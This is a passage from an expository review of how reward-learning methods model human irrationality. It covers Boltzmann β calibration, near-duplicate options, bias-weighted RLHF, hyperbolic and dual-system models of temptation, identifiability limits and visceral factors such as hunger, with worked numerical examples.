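Assuming too high a β was much worse than assuming too low a one. If a person makes a choice that is worse than the best option by some shortfall, then

P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−β × shortfall)

For a shortfall of 2, this limit is 0.14 at β = 1 but 0.000045 at β = 5. A modeller who assumes β = 5 therefore treats one ordinary slip as almost proving that the true reward function is false. Assuming too low a β does less harm because, if the person chooses perfectly, the true reward function is still among those that fit best, though the modeller is less sure of it. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when a good estimate isn't available.

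That advice needs qualifying when the modeller can choose which kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, the simulated people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10), less so at emergency stops (β = 1) and close to random in demonstrations (β = 0.1). A modeller who assumed β = 1 for all three underestimated how reliable comparisons were, and so didn't request them when they would have been most useful. Learning a separate β for each kind of feedback avoids this.

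Even when β is the same for every kind of feedback, its level affects which kind is most informative. Demonstrations reveal most when people are careful, because a demonstrator chooses from every possible path. A careless demonstrator often picks a path that reveals little about the reward, so a choice between two paths with informative differences works better. Some biases also affect only one kind of feedback. Someone who misjudges how slippery a floor is will give poor demonstrations, but can still compare two finished paths because the comparison requires no prediction.

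Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. To make demonstrating hard, they ran the game at six steps a second and had players keep sliding in the same direction if they pressed nothing. For each reward function in turn, they fitted β on the other four and then tried to infer the one left out. Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and, more clearly, when the modeller could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

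This shows that fitting β can help with real human errors, but these errors were of a kind that suits the method. The players knew what they were supposed to want and had no reason to want anything else, so most of their mistakes were probably slips of the fingers. The study did not test people who were tempted by the wrong option.

### Why a lower β cannot overturn a majority

A lower β makes the modeller less confident, but in a repeated choice between two options it never changes which one comes out ahead. Suppose the modeller considers two possibilities about the smoker: either smoking is better by 1, or abstaining is better by 1. Each evening with a cigarette multiplies the odds that smoking is better by exp(β), and each evening without one divides them by the same amount. Nine cigarettes in ten evenings make the odds exp(8β), starting from even odds:

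| β | Odds that smoking is better after 10 evenings | After 100 evenings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 to 1 | about 10³⁵ to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 to 1 | 3,000 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 0 | even | even |

Cutting β to a tenth only means that the modeller needs ten times as many evenings to reach the same wrong conclusion.

Calibration can't fix this either. Suppose an experimenter knew that abstaining was better by 1 and watched the smoker light up on nine evenings in ten. The best nonnegative β would be zero, and a modeller using it would ignore the smoker's choices altogether. That is better than being misled, but it leaves the modeller with no evidence about what the smoker wants.

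A β of −2.2 would describe the smoker correctly, and Liu and colleagues allow negative values for raters who tend to pick the worse answer. But someone with β = 1 for whom smoking is better by 2.2 behaves the same as someone with β = −1 for whom abstaining is better by 2.2, so the choices alone can't determine the sign of β. In Liu and colleagues' model, the sign comes from the part of β that they fix in advance.

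Fitting β helped with systematic biases in the gridworld because the same four colour values affected every move, so sound choices in one place could correct for biased choices in another. An invented example shows how β affects the balance between sound and biased choices. A shopper picks the cheaper of two similar products 20 times, saving an amount worth 1 to her each time. Then, in a rush at an airport, she makes one purchase that wastes an amount worth 8. The modeller wants to know whether she cares about price or ignores it, and at first thinks both equally likely.

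At β = 3, the single blunder outweighs the 20 sensible purchases, and the odds are about 33,000 to 1 that she doesn't care about price. At β = 1, the odds are 1.3 to 1 that she does care, and at β = 0.3 they are 2.7 to 1. A lower β can therefore correct the overall conclusion when most of the relevant choices are sound, but most of the smoker's choices are not.

### Letting β vary by situation

A single β is a poor description of a driver who is precise on motorways and clumsy in car parks. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaced it with a function β(s) that can take a different value in each state:

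P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) × r(s))

The sum runs over the states on the path. For one person, only the product β(s) × r(s) affects behaviour, so a driver who often scrapes the car when parking may be bad at parking or may not mind scratches. This ambiguity is worse than the one for a single β, because changing β(s) in one state changes how large the rewards there look relative to those elsewhere.

Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share a reward function but are skilled in different places. In preliminary gridworld tests, the method recovered the parameters of simulated agents that followed the model exactly. Lerner did not carry out the planned tests on recordings of people playing the cooking game Overcooked. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, reports that recent work on language models continues the idea by letting β vary with the type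 of context.

### Near-duplicate options

Some errors in the Boltzmann model come from how it counts options, and no value of β corrects them. The second, identical brand of cigarettes at the corner shop was one example. The same problem arises constantly in robotics, because any arm movement has countless near-copies.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a model that divides each path's weight by how crowded its surroundings are:

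P(path) ∝ exp(r(path)) / Σ similarity(path, other path)

The sum runs over all available paths, including the path itself, so three identical paths share the weight of one. Eighty people recruited online each saw one of two maps. On the map with one good path on each side of an obstacle, 47.5% went left. Given that figure, the Boltzmann model predicts that adding two more paths on the right will cut the share going left to 23%, while LESS predicts no change. On the map with the extra paths, 41% went left, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. Neither model predicted that people would slightly favour one of the three paths on the right.

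Because of the same flaw, someone using the Boltzmann model to infer a reward learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives and too much from an unusual one. In Bobu and colleagues' simulations, LESS recovered the reward better than the Boltzmann model when the simulated people followed LESS, and worse when they followed the Boltzmann model.

Results with real demonstrations were mixed. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and the researchers repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative paths. In two of the three tasks, LESS gave more consistent answers from a single demonstration, but the Boltzmann model was more consistent when they pooled all twelve. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the researchers could not tell which answers were more accurate. LESS also wouldn't help with the smoker, who has only two options.

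### Lowering β for comparisons that look biased

Horter and colleagues found a way to overturn a biased majority when training language models, which is to set β separately for each comparison according to which response the annotator chose. A language model acting as a judge reads the prompt, both responses and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

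β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. The main experiment uses k = 30 and θ = 0.40, so a choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. The researchers then run RLHF with these values of β.

Their main dataset, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of cognitive bias. For each question, they simulated three annotations that favoured the biased answer and one that favoured the correct answer. Before training on these annotations, the language model Mistral-7B gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. After training with a fixed β, it did so about 1.7% of the time, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. With β adjusted for each comparison, it did so 67.6% of the time, and 53.5% when biased annotations outnumbered correct ones by five to one.

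The method can reverse a majority because it gives the two answers to the same question different values of β. With three biased annotations and one correct one, the fitted reward favours the correct answer whenever its β is more than three times that of the biased answer. If β is 0.95 for the correct answer and 0.05 for the biased one, the ratio is 19. The method is not strictly a Boltzmann model, because β depends on the choice that the model is supposed to predict, and it is better understood as a way of weighting evidence.

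Another of their experiments shows that lowering β for difficult questions is not enough. On a smaller set of 205 questions, they set β by how likely each question was to provoke bias, regardless of which answer the annotator chose. The trained model gave the correct answer 9.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% for a fixed β of 1. When β depended on the chosen answer instead, the model scored 54.6%. If both answers to a question have the same β, the model learns to prefer the one most annotators chose, as with the smoker.

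The judge therefore supplies the information that reverses the majority. On CogBias the judge, another version of Mistral-7B, identified the more biased answer 82% of the time. The researchers had first used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the kinds that it got backwards and correct its judgements on them. Compared with training at a fixed β, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for every bias that the judge recognised at least 85% of the time, but by no more than 1 point for the four on which it did little better than guess. The annotations were simulated, and each question had an answer that the researchers could treat as correct. It is much harder to judge whether someone's smoking is a mistake, because there is no such answer.

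### When fitting β is enough

Fitting β corrects well for slips, such as those people make when steering an unfamiliar robot or labelling text in a hurry. It can also work despite some systematic mistakes, as long as sounder choices that depend on the same values outweigh them. The calibration task should resemble the real one, including its time pressure and temptations.

Calibration can also reveal that the correction is failing. If the fitted β is zero, the person may be choosing the worse option more often than the better one. If β differs greatly from one known reward to another, it probably won't transfer to an unknown reward. It is also a bad sign if the person's remaining errors lean the same way, as when a player always overshoots to the left.

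For the smoker, these warnings may never appear, because nobody knows the value of quitting. If the modeller sets the gap in value at 1 and fits β to the smoking record, smoking on nine evenings in ten gives a β of 2.2, while smoking on 99 in 100 gives 4.6. A higher β represents more rational choice, so the smoker appears more rational in the model the more reliably they give in to temptation.

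## Temptation and impulsive choice

Fitting β can explain why the smoker's choices vary, but not why they are biased towards cigarettes. Explaining that bias requires a different model of the planner, the process, including any biases, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. Researchers model temptation with two main families of planner. In discounting models, a person has one reward function but gives extra weight to whatever comes soonest. In dual-system models, two reward functions compete, and the person incurs a penalty for resisting an impulse.

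### How waiting reverses a preference

Suppose someone would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. When the 30th day comes, they take the $100. Reversing a plan like this without learning anything new is called time inconsistency. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, describe the typical experiment that finds it. People pick the larger, later reward when they choose in advance, but the smaller one when it is available immediately.

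Hyperbolic discounting produces this pattern by dividing a reward that is d days away by 1 + k × d, where k sets how steeply the person discounts. With k = 1, the sums are:

| Choice | Value of $100 | Value of $110 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now or tomorrow | 100 | 110 / 2 = 55 | $100 |
| In 30 or 31 days | 100 / 31 = 3.23 | 110 / 32 = 3.44 | $110 |

Under hyperbolic discounting with a discount rate k of 1 per day, waiting from today to tomorrow halves a reward's value, while waiting from day 30 to day 31 reduces it by about 3%. Someone with this rate would choose a reward today over one 10% larger tomorrow, but would choose the larger one if both were 30 days further away. Most people discount money far less steeply, but any k above 0.1 produces the same reversal.

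Exponential discounting, the standard assumption in IRL, multiplies a reward by the same factor γ for each day of delay. The relative weight of two dates then depends only on the gap between them, as *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out. Someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow must have a γ below 0.91, so would also take $100 in 30 days over $110 in 31. The economist Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads people to reverse such a choice as the dates get closer. Rawat and Rust still build their 2026 survey around people with a single exponential discount factor.

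Economists often use a compromise called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A reward available now counts in full, and one that is d days away is multiplied by b × δ^d. The factor δ is an ordinary daily discount, and the present-bias factor b, a number below 1, applies equally to everything that isn't immediate. (Economists usually write b as β, but here β is the rationality level.) With b = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, $110 tomorrow is worth about $65 today, so the person prefers $100 now. If the choice is between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, b applies to both rewards and cancels, so the person prefers the $110. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) traces the name to the economist David Laibson, who used the model in 1997 as an approximation to the hyperbolic one.

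The quasi-hyperbolic approximation to hyperbolic discounting is worst for short delays. Given a choice between $100 tomorrow and $110 the day after, the quasi-hyperbolic person waits for the $110, but the hyperbolic person with k = 1 takes the $100, because 100 / 2 is more than 110 / 3.

### Naive and sophisticated planning

A person's behavior depends on their discount function and on whether they foresee their own preference reversals. A sophisticated agent foresees these reversals and plans around them, while a naive agent does not foresee them.

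*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home has a reward of 0 and ends the episode. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, and each event takes one step. At the start, buying the membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than the 0 from going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home.

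| Planner | What the person does | Value seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute (sticks to the first plan) | Buys the membership and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Buys the membership and goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home without buying | 0 |

All three people have the same reward function, but a modeller who assumed exponential discounting would probably conclude that the sophisticated person doesn't care about fitness. The modeller would have to attribute the naive person's unused membership to a slip or to a liking for owning memberships.

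Sophistication can also hide a bias completely. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) considers a task that takes more effort each day it is put off. Suppose it takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.3 on Friday and 1.69 on Saturday, the last possible day, and that people feel effort 1.5 times as strongly on the day they make it. On Thursday, a naive person compares 1.5 now with 1.3 on Friday and waits. On Friday, they compare 1.95 with 1.69, wait again, and end up doing the task on Saturday, when it takes the most effort. A sophisticated person knows on Thursday that waiting means doing it on Saturday, so they compare 1.5 with 1.69 and do the task at once. An unbiased person would also do it at once, so a modeller who sees only this task can't tell the two apart.

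*Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017) reports extensive evidence that people act more naively in some situations and with more sophistication in others, so a modeller can't assume that people are always one kind of planner.

### Inferring the reward and the bias together

Evans and colleagues treated the reward, the bias and the person's beliefs as unknowns to be inferred together. Their simulated person chooses by a Boltzmann rule with an extra variable d, the delay between the moment of planning and the action:

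P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

U is the reward function. The average is over possible next states s′ and the actions a′ the person expects to take there. A naive planner predicts those actions with P(a′ | s′, d + 1), as if the person would still measure delays from now when making the later choice. A sophisticated planner uses P(a′ | s′, 0). Only the sophisticated planner predicts correctly, because both kinds act with d = 0 when they reach s′.

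Evans and colleagues allowed for ignorance by modelling a person who has a probability distribution over possible states instead of knowing the true one. The person updates this distribution by Bayes' rule after each observation and uses it to average the expected reward of each action, so they may walk to a restaurant without knowing that it is closed.

The modeller then has five unknowns: the reward function U, the person's initial beliefs, the discount strength k, the rationality level β, and the type of planner (not discounting, naive or sophisticated). The modeller applies Bayes' rule as in the standard method, but to combinations of all five instead of to reward functions alone. Evans and colleagues gave each unknown a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the ranges into a grid and calculated the probability of every combination.

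Their main example is a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point than D2, which is beside the shortest route to the café. Alice starts along that route but stops to eat at D2. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids D2.

Alice's walk makes no sense under the standard model. If she wanted a donut, she should have gone to D1, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Temptation explains it. Suppose a donut is worth 4 to her and the café 10, that k = 1, and that D1 is 3 steps away, D2 is 4, and the café is 6 by the short route and 8 by the long one. (These numbers are invented.) From the start, the options are worth:

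| Destination | Value from the start |
|---|---|
| D1 | 4 / 4 = 1.00 |
| D2 | 4 / 5 = 0.80 |
| Café by the short route | 10 / 7 = 1.43 |
| Café by the long route | 10 / 9 = 1.11 |

Alice is naive, so she heads for the café by the short route. At the door of D2, the donut is worth 4 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 10 / 3 = 3.33, so she goes in. Beth has the same rewards but is sophisticated. She knows that on the short route she would go into D2, which is worth only 0.80 from the start, so she takes the long route, the best remaining option.

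The walks also limit what the rewards could be. With these distances, Alice's path implies that the café is worth between 7 and 12. Below 7 she would have gone to D1, and above 12 she would have walked past D2. Evans and colleagues' model similarly inferred from Alice's walk that either her choices were very noisy or she was naive, and that if she was naive, the café was worth more to her than a donut, but not too much more. For Beth, the café's reward had to be balanced against the discount strength, because if the café had been much better than a donut, she could have taken the short route without giving in.

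False beliefs could also explain these choices. If the noodle shop was closed and Beth didn't know, she may have taken the long route to eat noodles and then settled for the café. Under the model, this is plausible only if she was confident that the shop was open and also valued noodles highly. If she thought it was closed, her walk is no evidence of how much she liked noodles. Similarly, Alice may not have known that D1 was open.

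In another example, the same person appears in three episodes, eating donuts in two and taking Beth's long route to the café in the third. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 (± 0.05) that the person prefers the café, and the probability rose further under a prior that made high noise less likely. Their model can infer a preference that matches only a minority of the choices because the long detour is hard to explain for someone who simply likes donuts. Fitting a single β to two repeated options can never do this. However, a probability of 0.59 means odds of only about 1.4 to 1, and the smoker's record contains no detours to provide similar evidence.

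The model can also explain procrastination. In a talk on the work, Evans and colleagues describe someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper but keeps putting it off. Doing the work has a one-time utility of −1, and afterwards brings a reward R on each remaining day until the friend submits the paper. If R is 0.5 and six days of benefit remain, the rewards total 3, which far outweighs the effort. A naive person with k = 1 still won't do it. On the day after the promise, starting now feels worth −1 + 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7) = −0.20, while starting tomorrow feels worth about +0.05. A day later, too little time is left for even starting tomorrow to seem worthwhile.

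If someone promises to help and then does nothing for seven days, a modeller who assumes optimal planning concludes that the person hardly cares about helping. The modeller also concludes that the person's choices are very noisy, because an optimal planner who didn't intend to do the work wouldn't have promised to do it. Allowing for discounting raises the estimate of how much the person cares, because steep discounting explains part of the delay. The estimate remains low, as it should, because some people who don't help really don't care.

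### What people inferred from the same maps

Alice and Beth are invented, so these inferences can't be checked against their real preferences. Evans and colleagues instead compared the model's inferences with people's judgements, assuming that people are good at inferring one another's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, and had seen two earlier episodes suggesting that she preferred the café. They then rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice, the top-rated explanation was that the donut had tempted her, ahead of wanting variety, preferring donuts, and the café being too far. For Beth, it was that she was avoiding temptation, ahead of wanting variety, liking the walk, and wanting to try the noodle shop.

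This result was likely because people had already seen what the walker preferred in the earlier episodes. In the second experiment, Evans and colleagues removed those episodes and no longer said that the walker knew the facts. They asked 31 people to explain Alice's walk and 40 to explain Beth's in their own words, then sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". Explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as liking D2 better than D1, were now more common than those based on temptation. The model also ranked them above temptation, because even a naive or sophisticated planner takes these routes only if the rewards fall within a narrow range, such as 7 to 12 for Alice.

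The model and the participants agreed on the three highest-scoring kinds of explanation, but this is a weak test because the only remaining category was "other". The more useful finding is that temptation isn't the first explanation people think of when they know nothing about a walker's past.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut meals and one café meal, and 54% inferred that the person preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. Evans and colleagues give a 95% range of plus or minus 7 points (47% to 61%), which includes an even split. The true range is probably wider. If each person gave one answer, 7 points is one standard error, and the 95% range is about plus or minus 14 points.

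An even split would still show that many people don't treat the most frequent choice as the preferred one, since someone who only counted meals would choose donuts. It would not show that they, or the model, would be right about a real person. Evans and colleagues named finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work.

### Two reward functions in one person

Discounting models explain temptation through timing, but people can also be torn between options that arrive together. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who in the morning wants a vegetarian lunch and at lunchtime craves a hamburger. They give each meal two scores. The commitment score u is how good the meal is when there is no alternative, and the temptation score v is how strongly it tempts. The value of a menu is

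U(menu) = max(u + v) − max(v)

The person eats the meal with the highest u + v. Self-control reduces their utility by the v of the most tempting meal on the menu minus the v of the meal they eat.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 5 and v = 0, while the hamburger has u = 2 and v = 2. The person chooses the vegetarian dish because its u + v is 5 and the hamburger's is 4, but resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 2, to 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish would be worth 5. If the hamburger's v rises to 4, the person eats it, and the menu is worth 2, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

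Pure discounting models leave out the case in which someone resists temptation and suffers for it. In their 2002 paper, Gul and Pesendorfer show that, for finite choice problems without chance, their model reproduces quasi-hyperbolic behaviour when temptation is so strong that the person always gives in. Quasi-hyperbolic models cannot reproduce everything in theirs, because a quasi-hyperbolic person never suffers from resisting temptation.

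Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proposed a related "dual-self" model in 2006, in which the impulsive self cares only about immediate rewards. Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, extended the idea to an impulsive system that looks ahead, and to any Markov decision process. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and deliberate. Each has its own reward function and discount factor. The person maximises

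r₂(a) − ψ × (r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' rewards, a* is the action with the highest r₁, and ψ is the control cost, the amount subtracted for each unit of system 1 reward that the person gives up. For a single choice, this is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula with u = r₂ and v = ψ × r₁.

Peysakhovich's example is a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie:

| | System 1 reward | System 2 reward |
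|---|---|---|
| Donut | 1 | −1 |
| Kale | 0 | 1 |

For a snack now, the donut is worth −1 and kale is worth 1 − ψ, so the dieter chooses kale only if ψ is at most 2. For a snack tomorrow, each system multiplies its rewards by its own discount factor, γ₁ for system 1 and γ₂ for system 2. Kale is then worth γ₂ − ψ × γ₁ and the donut −γ₂, so the dieter chooses kale if ψ is at most 2 × γ₂ / γ₁. With γ₂ = 0.99 and γ₁ = 0.6, the limit rises to 3.3.

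When ψ is between 2 and 3.3, the dieter eats a donut today but commits to kale for tomorrow. At ψ = 3, for instance, kale is worth −2 and the donut −1 for today, but kale is worth −0.81 and the donut −0.99 for tomorrow. The reversal looks like hyperbolic discounting, although both systems discount exponentially.

### Inferring two sets of rewards

Over a sequence of steps, the control cost depends on what system 1 is assumed to expect the person to do later. Peysakhovich calls system 1 naive if its values are calculated as though the person will follow system 1's best policy from the next step onwards, and sophisticated if they are calculated from what the person will actually do. These terms describe only system 1's forecast here, whereas in the discounting models they describe the whole person's.

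In the naive version, every step that doesn't lead towards the donut has a control cost, even if the person will never eat it. In the sophisticated version, the person follows the policy with the highest combined value V₂ + ψ × V₁, where V₁ and V₂ are the discounted totals of the two systems' rewards. Turning away early then adds no control cost if the person would have turned away later anyway. Peysakhovich thinks the naive version is more psychologically plausible, but calls the choice between them an open empirical question.

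Peysakhovich tested a sophisticated and a naive simulated dieter in a grid containing one donut and one kale smoothie, with ψ = 5 and the same discount factors as before. Starting from the corner, both detoured around the donut to reach the kale smoothie. The sophisticated dieter passed one step away from the donut. The naive dieter stayed much further away, where the discounted donut was worth less to system 1 and was therefore easier to resist. Dieters who started close to the donut ate it.

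For the inference test, Peysakhovich simulated 50 walks for each kind of dieter, starting from anywhere on the grid. The noise parameter was 0.01, but this is a temperature, by which the values are divided, so β is 100. At that level, a person takes an option that is better by only 0.05 more than 99% of the time. The inference algorithms also knew the true discount factors. Averaged over 16 repetitions, the results were:

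| Model used for inference | Data from naive version | Data from sophisticated version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | Wrong: the dieter likes donuts | Wrong: the dieter likes donuts |
| Naive dual-system | Right: only system 1 likes donuts | Wrong |
| Sophisticated dual-system | Right order of preferences | Right: only system 1 likes donuts |

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fails on dieters who give in to temptation and eat a donut, because a model with one reward function can fit that choice only by giving the donut a positive reward. An assistant that relied on this inferred reward would offer a dieter a donut rather than nothing.

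A dual-system model therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer. Applying the naive version to the sophisticated dieter led to the same mistake as ordinary IRL, even though the two versions differ only in what system 1 expects. The test was also easier than working with real people, because the data came from the models themselves, with hardly any noise, and nobody can observe a real person's two discount factors. Even so, methods that improved the fit step by step got stuck at poor answers, so Peysakhovich had to use a slower global search.

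### What unlimited data leave open

Even with unlimited data on someone's choices and exact knowledge of how they discount, a modeller can't recover their whole reward function. In a 2025 paper, Skalse and Abate proved what the data can determine for naive and sophisticated planners with Boltzmann noise, in environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Whatever the discount function, the data determine only the differences in value between actions in the same state, as that type of planner calculates them, just as they do under exponential discounting.

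These gaps are not enough to work out what the person would do without the bias. Suppose two smokers both discount hyperbolically with k = 1. For one, a cigarette brings a utility of 5 tonight and −8 tomorrow, so tonight it seems worth 5 − 8/2 = 1. For the other, it brings 1 tonight and nothing tomorrow. They smoke equally often at any β. Without discounting, a cigarette is worth −3 to the first smoker and 1 to the second, so only the first would be better off quitting.

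Even a choice made a day in advance may not distinguish the two smokers. A day ahead, smoking tomorrow evening is worth 5/2 − 8/3 = −0.17 to the first smoker and 0.5 to the second. If both are sophisticated, the first would rule out the cigarette if given the chance, and the second would not. But if the second smoker also gets a reward of 0.67 from ruling it out, perhaps because it feels virtuous, the two behave identically again.

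Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general. In nearly every environment of the kind they studied, if two discount functions weigh the next step differently relative to the present, then for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour as the first under one discount function but different behaviour under the other. The same holds for the best policy under exponential discounting. So it is not generally safe to infer a reward function from the choices of someone who discounts hyperbolically and then maximise it with a more patient discount function, which is what someone correcting for temptation would want to do.

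The theorem allows any reward on any step, including a reward for ruling out a cigarette. Economists can infer more by restricting the possible rewards. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) studies sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic people under exclusion restrictions, meaning that the analyst knows in advance that certain situations give the same immediate reward but lead to different futures. Differences in behaviour between these situations then reflect how the person weighs the future. This narrows the possible values of b and δ to a set whose size depends on the number of periods or states. The method relies on people foreseeing their own bias and does not readily extend to naive people.

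Without such restrictions, an analyst may learn nothing about bias even from clear procrastination. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) finds that an analyst cannot identify present bias from the dates on which people complete a task without specific assumptions about how the costs and benefits vary. The friend who never sends comments looked biased partly because the cost of the work was fixed at 1 every day in the model. If the cost varies and only the friend can see it, an unbiased person might also keep waiting for a day when it is lower.

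Choices can still rule out some models of how a person plans. *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) considers people who first narrow down their options and later pick from what remains. A naive planner keeps whichever set contains the option that looks best at the time. If someone keeps one set and rejects another, then does the reverse on a different occasion, they can't be a naive planner with fixed preferences. A test like this can show that a model is wrong, but passing it does not show which reward function is right.

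### Which reward is the true one

Even a modeller who knew every parameter would have to decide which ones describe what the person wants and which describe a mistake. Evans and colleagues take the undiscounted reward function as the person's preference and treat hyperbolic discounting as a bias. In the gym example, buying a membership and exercising is worth 13 without discounting. With discounting, it is worth 1 to the person at the start, and exercising is worth −1 once they have the membership.

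Much of the economic literature on time inconsistency instead uses what the person wants before the temptation arrives as its standard. This can conflict with the undiscounted total. If exercising had a reward of −19, the gym plan would be worth −0.5 from the start, so the person wouldn't even intend to go. But the undiscounted total would be 10, so an assistant using it would push for a membership the person never wanted.

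Dual-system models seem to avoid the question of which moment counts, because the same two systems are present throughout. Peysakhovich counts this as an advantage, but the advantage depends on assuming that system 2's reward is the person's true one. That assumption is reasonable for a dieter who wants to stick to a diet. But Peysakhovich also cites evidence that the systems differ over risk, generosity and moral decisions, where it is less obvious that the deliberate choice should always prevail. For example, someone who impulsively gives money to a stranger, but would have kept it after some thought, has not clearly made a mistake.

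The value of removing a temptation also depends on whether the effort of resisting it counts. A dieter with ψ = 1.5 chooses kale even with a donut on the table. If only system 2's reward counts, the outcome is worth 1 with or without the donut, so removing it achieves nothing. If the control cost counts too, the outcome is worth −0.5 with the donut there and 1 without it. An observer who records only what the dieter eats would see no reason to remove the donut, because the dieter eats kale either way.

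Gul and Pesendorfer count the burden of resisting temptation, and they tie welfare closely to choice. On their view, the choices people make before temptation arrives reveal their interests, including choices about which temptations to face. They apply this view to cigarette taxes. If their model predicts that smokers will want a higher tax, but smokers vote against it, they conclude that the model is wrong. By contrast, an economist who judges by what smokers want before temptation arrives can find that the tax benefits them regardless of how they would vote.

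## Hunger, craving and other visceral states

Hunger, craving and pain can reverse a choice within an hour, but the models of temptation in the last section don't account for whether the person facing the donut has just had lunch.

In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) called these states visceral factors, and included thirst, sexual desire, anger and fear among them. Each feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and changes how attractive things are relative to one another. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant even when no food is nearby, and it makes food more attractive.

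Loewenstein gives several reasons not to treat hunger as a temporary change of taste, though doing so would be simpler. Visceral factors like hunger and pain change faster than tastes, depend on circumstances such as how long ago someone ate, and leave no lasting change in what the person likes. They also affect well-being directly. Anyone in pain would be better off without it, whereas whether someone would be better off with different tastes is a philosophical question.

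If two snacks are equally filling, the discomfort of hunger affects both options equally and cancels out of the comparison. A modeller could therefore watch thousands of such choices without learning how bad it is to be hungry. An assistant might do more good by preventing a craving than by satisfying it, but to learn this it would need to see what people give up to avoid the craving.

### How intensity changes choice

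As a visceral factor gets stronger, it narrows attention in three ways. Goods unrelated to it lose value. Cocaine users, for example, describe binges in which food, sleep, money and family stop mattering. People also become more selfish, which is why interrogators use hunger and lack of sleep to get prisoners to betray their friends. And people become short-sighted, but only about the good the visceral factor concerns. A hungry person may choose a small meal now over a better one later, yet choose between money now and later as anyone else would. A discount rate fitted to hungry people's food choices may therefore be useless for predicting their savings.

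Weak visceral factors do little harm. Someone who is slightly sleepy sensibly goes home early. At moderate strength, people start to struggle against their own impulses, for example by putting the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom. At the extreme, they may not be making a decision at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel.

To express this mathematically, Loewenstein distinguishes the actual value of an option, v, which is the value implied by behaviour, from its desired value, v_d, which is the value the person considers to be in their own interest. Both can depend on the intensity a of the visceral factor. His first proposition is that, for something available immediately and for intensities above a neutral level,

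if a′ > a and v_d(x′, a′) = v_d(x, a), then v(x′, a′) > v(x, a)

If two options are equally worthwhile by the person's own standard, the one that comes with the stronger visceral factor influences behaviour more. Because v_d also depends on a, hunger can both raise the real value of food and make people overvalue it.

The second proposition is that this gap between actual and desired value almost disappears when people decide about the future. The third is that if hunger rises by the same amount today and tomorrow, food today becomes more attractive relative to food tomorrow. Loewenstein considers the third especially easy to test because it doesn't involve desired value, which an experimenter can't observe. He calls all of these claims propositions rather than findings because the evidence for them was still tentative.

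### Why nearness in time is not enough

Hyperbolic discounting also predicts that people will plan well and then give in. But it applies to every kind of reward, and Loewenstein points out that people are much more impulsive about some things than others. It also doesn't explain why a cookie shop would pump the smell of baking into a shopping mall, since the smell doesn't make the cookies available any sooner.

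The two accounts make different predictions about childbirth. In a 1984 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski, most of the pregnant women said they wanted to avoid anaesthesia, and most changed their minds once labour began. He attributed this to hyperbolic discounting. Loewenstein objects that discounting should have made at least some of them change their minds as the date approached, and none did so before labour started. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds, so inexperience doesn't explain the reversals.

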